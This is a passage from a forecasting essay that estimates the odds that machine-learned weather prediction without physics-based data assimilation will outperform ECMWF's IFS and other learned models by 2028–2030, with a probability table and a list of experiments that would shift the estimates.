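It is less certain that someone will build such a system and prove its lead in time. ECMWF, NVIDIA, Google and several Chinese groups are working on the problem, and AI coding agents already do some of this work. But a developer who wants the best forecast has little reason to give up a physics-based analysis that is already available. WeatherNext 3, for example, still uses one. Other researchers keep the framework of data assimilation and replace only parts of it with neural networks. If success is possible, the chance that someone demonstrates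 it in time is about 65% to 80%, allowing for these obstacles and the lack of an agreed test.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 49% to 72%, or roughly 50% to 70%. These figures are judgements. Two related outcomes have very different odds.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A system without physics-based data assimilation beats the IFS in a fair test by the end of 2028 | 80–90% |
| Such a system beats the best learned model started from a physics-based analysis by the end of 2030 | 50–70% |
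| ECMWF stops producing a physics-based analysis by the end of 2030 | Under 5% |

The last figure is low because an organisation can keep a method long after another method has matched it. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) says the centre's objective is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both approaches. ECMWF also needs a physics-based analysis for ERA6.

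The experiment that would change the middle estimate most is a comparison of a year of forecasts made by an unmodified model, such as AIFS, from a learned starting state and from ECMWF's analysis. If the learned state gave better forecasts and an independent centre confirmed the result, the estimate should rise above 85%. A clear win for GraphDOP on five-day Z500 forecasts in winter would raise it less, to perhaps 75%. The estimate should fall to about 35% if systems with longer memories still trail by most of a day at the end of 2027, or if FuXiWeather2's advantage in the lower atmosphere disappears when another group repeats the test.
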